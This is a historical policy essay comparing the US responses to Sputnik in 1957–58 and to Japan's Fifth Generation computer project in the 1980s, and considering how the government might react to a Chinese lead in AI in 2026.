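In April 1957 Eisenhower appointed the Gaither Committee to study a $40 billion proposal for bomb shelters. The committee expanded its study to all of American defense and delivered its report just after Sputnik. It assumed that the Soviet Union had already passed the United States in intercontinental missiles, and warned that American bombers might be almost completely vulnerable by 1959. It wanted to raise the planned initial number of American intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. Its most urgent proposals would have cost an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years.

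The National Security Council discussed the report on November 7. Eisenhower said it would be interesting to see how long they could keep it secret. By December it had leaked, and *The Washington Post* reported that it showed the nation in the gravest danger in its history. Eisenhower could not rebut the story without revealing what the U-2 had photographed, so the public learned of the report's warning but not the evidence against it.

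Within a day of Sputnik's launch, Senator Stuart Symington demanded an investigation and blamed Eisenhower's tight budgets. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, arranged for his own subcommittee to investigate instead. Both men were possible Democratic candidates for president in 1960, and Johnson thought a bipartisan inquiry would make him look like a statesman. He opened it on November 25 by saying that the satellites had called into question even America's equality with Russia, according to Time's *Unpleasant Information*. The physicist Edward Teller then gave four hours of gloomy testimony. By January the subcommittee had heard 73 witnesses, according to NASA's *60 years ago*.

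The hearings also led Congress to offer proposals as well as complaints. Eilene Galloway, who analyzed the testimony for Johnson, said they had turned space from a purely military problem into a source of peaceful benefits as well. Senators proposed giving the space program to the Atomic Energy Commission or to a new science department. With Congress about to take over space policy, the defense secretary put military space work under the new ARPA, and the White House announced that it was considering a civilian agency.

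Eisenhower did not want a civilian space agency at first. On February 4, 1958, he told Republican leaders that he would rather have a good rocket than hit the moon, because the United States had no enemy there. His science adviser, James Killian, persuaded him to support the agency within about a month. In July, Eisenhower accepted a council on space policy that he disliked, because Senate Majority Leader Lyndon Johnson insisted on it and Eisenhower wanted the bill creating NASA to pass quickly.

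### How alarmed the public was

In October 1958 the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the polls at a seminar in Washington and concluded that if Sputnik had caused any trauma, it was in Washington and not among the general public (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, *American Reactions to Crisis*, 1958). Officials had judged public feeling by the amount of news coverage. *The New York Times* gave the launch a three-row headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* ran a short article on page three. Michael thought the *Sentinel*'s coverage was closer to how most Americans felt.

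The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13% of its sample thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind. Another 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65% believed the country could launch a satellite within 30 days, but it took almost four months. Some of this calm came from ignorance. In Baltimore, only about 17% of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the many articles published after the first Soviet launch barely changed that. Two months after that launch, an estimated 4% of Americans had seen either Soviet satellite.

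A separate survey by Claude Robinson, quoted in *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, found that 95% of Americans had heard of Sputnik and 40% had dismissed it without serious thought. Only 39% thought Eisenhower had failed to provide leadership on missiles, while 69% blamed science education and 63% blamed rivalry among the armed services. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, but Robinson concluded that the drop had come in the summer, before Sputnik.

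Other polls showed more alarm. American Heritage cites a Gallup poll in which half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958, more than a third thought the Soviets could destroy most American cities within hours. The first figure almost matches the 49% in the Opinion Research Corporation's poll who thought the country was behind, so the surveys disagree less than they seem to. Many people accepted that the Soviets were ahead in rockets and expected the United States to catch up. The fear of destruction is harder to reconcile with the other results, but by then people had also read about the Gaither report, Johnson's hearings and the explosion of the Vanguard rocket, so politicians and journalists may have caused some of the alarm they were describing.

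Historians disagree about how well Eisenhower handled Sputnik. Robert Divine thinks he was right to refuse drastic measures but failed a basic test of leadership by not convincing Americans that they were safe. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that the vast majority of Americans never panicked, and that politicians and the news media created the crisis, some sincerely and others because they saw that the president was vulnerable. If Mieczkowski is right, the people Eisenhower failed to reassure were mostly politicians and journalists rather than ordinary voters. Some of them wanted larger budgets and would have been hard to persuade with a speech.

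The president nevertheless acted as if the public was frightened. *Public opinion and external threats* (Payne, 1994) uses declassified records to show that Eisenhower changed many defense programs to meet what he took to be public demands. He admitted privately that at least two-thirds of one supplementary spending request was to calm public fears and met no real security need. Defense spending rose by about $2 billion because of Sputnik, the Gaither report and claims that the Soviets had more missiles. This evidence fits Michael's account quite well, since a president can respond to public fear even if he overestimates it.

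### Plans older than Sputnik

Much of what the government did in the following year had begun before October 1957.

| Result | What already existed | What changed after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential science advisers, November 1957 | A science committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization | Eisenhower moved it to the White House and appointed Killian |
| Explorer 1, January 1958 | The Army rocket tested in 1956 | The Army got permission to launch a satellite |
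| NASA, July 1958 | An aeronautics committee founded in 1915 | Congress gave it a new name and the civilian space program |
| National Defense Education Act, September 1958 | A plan to improve mathematics and science teaching | Members of Congress became eager to pass it |

After Sputnik, Eisenhower could present the education law as an emergency program. He had tried for two years to get federal money for classrooms, but the proposals had been caught up in the fight over racial segregation. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that he and Eisenhower decided before the launch to emphasize mathematics and science instead. After it, Eisenhower asked for $1.6 billion over four years, including 10,000 scholarships a year. The House replaced the scholarships with loans, which he preferred.

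The new agencies therefore reflected what American officials had ready more than the size of the Soviet lead. Congress could hardly have created NASA four months after Eisenhower proposed it without a committee that had studied flight since 1915. Sputnik made such plans much easier to pass.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The closest precedent in AI began in 1982, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Project. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes a national effort, centered on an institute called ICOT, to build a new type of computer that would work with knowledge. Japan had overtaken American companies in memory chips within about a decade, and many Americans feared the same would happen in AI.

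At DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, Robert Kahn ran the office that funded computer research. In September 1982 he wrote a plan for a six-year program in microelectronics, supercomputers and AI that would cost between $648 million and $730 million (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). Kahn called AI the "last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field" and justified the amount by citing competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on some AI technology.

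Kahn had other reasons for wanting the money. He believed that American computer research had received too little funding in the 1970s, and that several technologies were ready for rapid progress. His director, Robert Cooper, wanted military applications that Congress could understand. Their plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), does not mention Japan in its executive summary. It promised self-driving vehicles, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. It estimated a cost of about $600 million over five years, starting with $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986.

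Congress heard a good deal about Japan, though. *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, argued that Japan was about to take over a technology Americans had invented. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee and recommended DARPA, which had long funded his work, as one of the bodies that could respond. In April a senior House staff member told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and should ask for substantially more money.

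Cooper and Kahn had both visited Japan and come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical approach, but they used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later said of his private conversations with members of Congress. On December 8, 1983, President Reagan signed the law approving the program.

American companies responded separately by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium for long-term research, in January 1983. Time's *A U.S. high-tech combine* reported that ten companies were funding it and that Bobby Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, would run it. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget approaching $70 million. Competitors that do research together risk antitrust lawsuits, and Multinational Monitor (1984) noted that the Justice Department's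 informal approval did not satisfy MCC's supporters. In 1984 Congress passed a law that cut such ventures' potential liability to a third of the normal level.

The feared Japanese lead never came. According to *The Billion-Dollar Gamble That Spooked the West*, the Fifth Generation project had not met its goals by 1992, but it prompted new programs in Britain and the rest of Europe. Strategic Computing grew into a ten-year program costing about $1 billion, but it also failed to deliver the general machine intelligence it had promised.

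### How much Japan mattered

Even at the time, people disagreed about whether the American response to Japan was Strategic Computing or MCC. *Communications of the ACM* called MCC the boldest of the American responses in the introduction to *Cooperation is key*, its interview with Inman. Many who worked on Strategic Computing told Roland and Shiman that the technology had simply been ready. Roland and Shiman weigh that explanation against Reagan's military buildup, the success of "smart" weapons in the Falklands War, the ambitions of Kahn and Cooper, and Japan.

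They conclude that competition with Japan was the argument that did the most to sell the program in Congress, although Kahn and Cooper believed it less than their other arguments. Fear of Japan probably had less effect on the program's contents. Kahn first conceived the program in 1981, before the Japanese project had started work, and the plan DARPA published in 1983 asked for no more money than his 1982 draft. Without Japan, DARPA might still have won a smaller program, since Reagan was already increasing defense spending, but Congress would have been harder to persuade.

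Concern about Japan changed American supercomputer policy more slowly. In August 1983, 165 people from government, universities and industry met at Los Alamos to discuss a separate Japanese supercomputer project. This time nobody had arrived with a finished plan, and the participants could not agree on what the government should do. A White House office did not produce a strategy until 1987. The strategy included $1.74 billion of new spending over five years and led to a national program in the 1990s.

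### What turned alarm into reorganization

In both 1958 and 1983 the plan had powerful sponsors. Killian could talk to the president, and Johnson could move a bill through the Senate. Cooper had the support of his superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, and had sounded out Congress before he published anything. Two respected engineers on a Pentagon advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was ready for the applications DARPA had chosen, but the panel didn't report until December 1984, a year after Reagan had signed the law.

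The two cases differed most in whether there was an organization to blame. In 1957 critics could point to the separate satellite program and the rivalry among the armed services, and the government took space work away from the services. In 1983 nobody thought DARPA had caused Japan's progress, and Congress gave DARPA money without changing its structure. Two cases can't prove a rule, but it is reasonable to expect a government to spend more when it feels threatened and to reorganize only when it also thinks one of its own organizations has failed.

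A reassuring explanation can keep a government from reacting to a rival's apparent lead if people believe it. Eisenhower had one in 1957, but he could not show the evidence, and his critics had no reason to accept it. In 1983 Cooper and Kahn had good grounds to say that Japan was behind, but they wanted Congress to approve their program, so they had reason not to press the point. After China's hypersonic test in 2021, by contrast, General Milley could point to American work on such missiles, and the government created no new agency for them. Officials' statements about a rival depend partly on what they want, so their silence or alarm is poor evidence of who leads.

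### What would be different in 2026

The armed services built Eisenhower's rockets, and he could order the Army to launch one. No president has such control over frontier AI. Egan, Michaels and Withers point out in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, that private companies own almost 94% of the computing power in the United States. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to invest as much as $320 billion in 2025, roughly 6,400 times what DARPA requested for the first year of Strategic Computing, without adjusting for inflation. A government that wanted to catch up with China would have to pay these companies, change the rules they work under or take control of some of their work. Any of these would be harder than moving rocket teams from one federal agency to another.

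The government could build on an organization it already has, CAISI. Egan and colleagues want to make it the lead agency on AI risks, with enough money to do the job. They also want officials to write contingency plans so that the government can act quickly. Their proposals concern dangerous AI more than a Chinese lead, but they could serve for both. CAISI might become the core of a larger agency, as the aeronautics committee did in 1958. But a president who did not want a new agency could point to CAISI and say that the government was already dealing with the problem.

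The conflicting proposals that followed Kimi K3 suggest that agreeing on a remedy is harder now than in 1958. Strategic Computing suggests a way around this, because people with different aims could all support it. DeLauer saw it as a weapon in the Cold War, some researchers saw it as an AI program, and others saw it simply as "a pot of money". In 2026, money for research and computing power would probably attract the same kind of coalition, but a new regulator would not.

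The most important difference may be that officials can already attribute Chinese progress to distillation, which spares them from admitting that American policy failed. If a Chinese developer did something important first, they could instead blame the companies that sold chips to China or the agency that regulates those sales. If they blamed the agency, it might well be the one they reorganized.

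### What surveys suggest about a Chinese lead

Polls are an uncertain guide to how Americans would react. At the 1958 seminar, the psychologist Raymond Bauer described 1945 trade surveys in which a majority wanted to keep tariffs, but 75% also wanted to extend a law for lowering them. Many respondents did not know what a tariff was. Questions about AI have a similar problem. In a 2018 survey experiment, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave Americans different arguments about an AI arms race with China. On average, respondents mildly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

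That experiment is old, and its participants were not told that China had already taken the lead. In a more direct experiment, researchers would tell a random half of the sample that it had, then ask everyone about a policy with a stated drawback, such as higher taxes or a government takeover of an AI project. Even then, respondents would be reading a paragraph on a screen, without the weeks of headlines, hearings and leaks that followed Sputnik.

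Sputnik changed opinion abroad more lastingly than opinion in the United States. The U.S. Information Agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) found that American launches had restored much of the country's scientific reputation, but that the world still rated Soviet power far higher than before Sputnik. An earlier agency report, as summarized by NASA, concluded that near-hysteria in the United States had made friendly countries more worried. An American government facing a Chinese lead in AI would have the same problem, because the alarm that helps pass a program at home also signals to allies that the United States has fallen behind.
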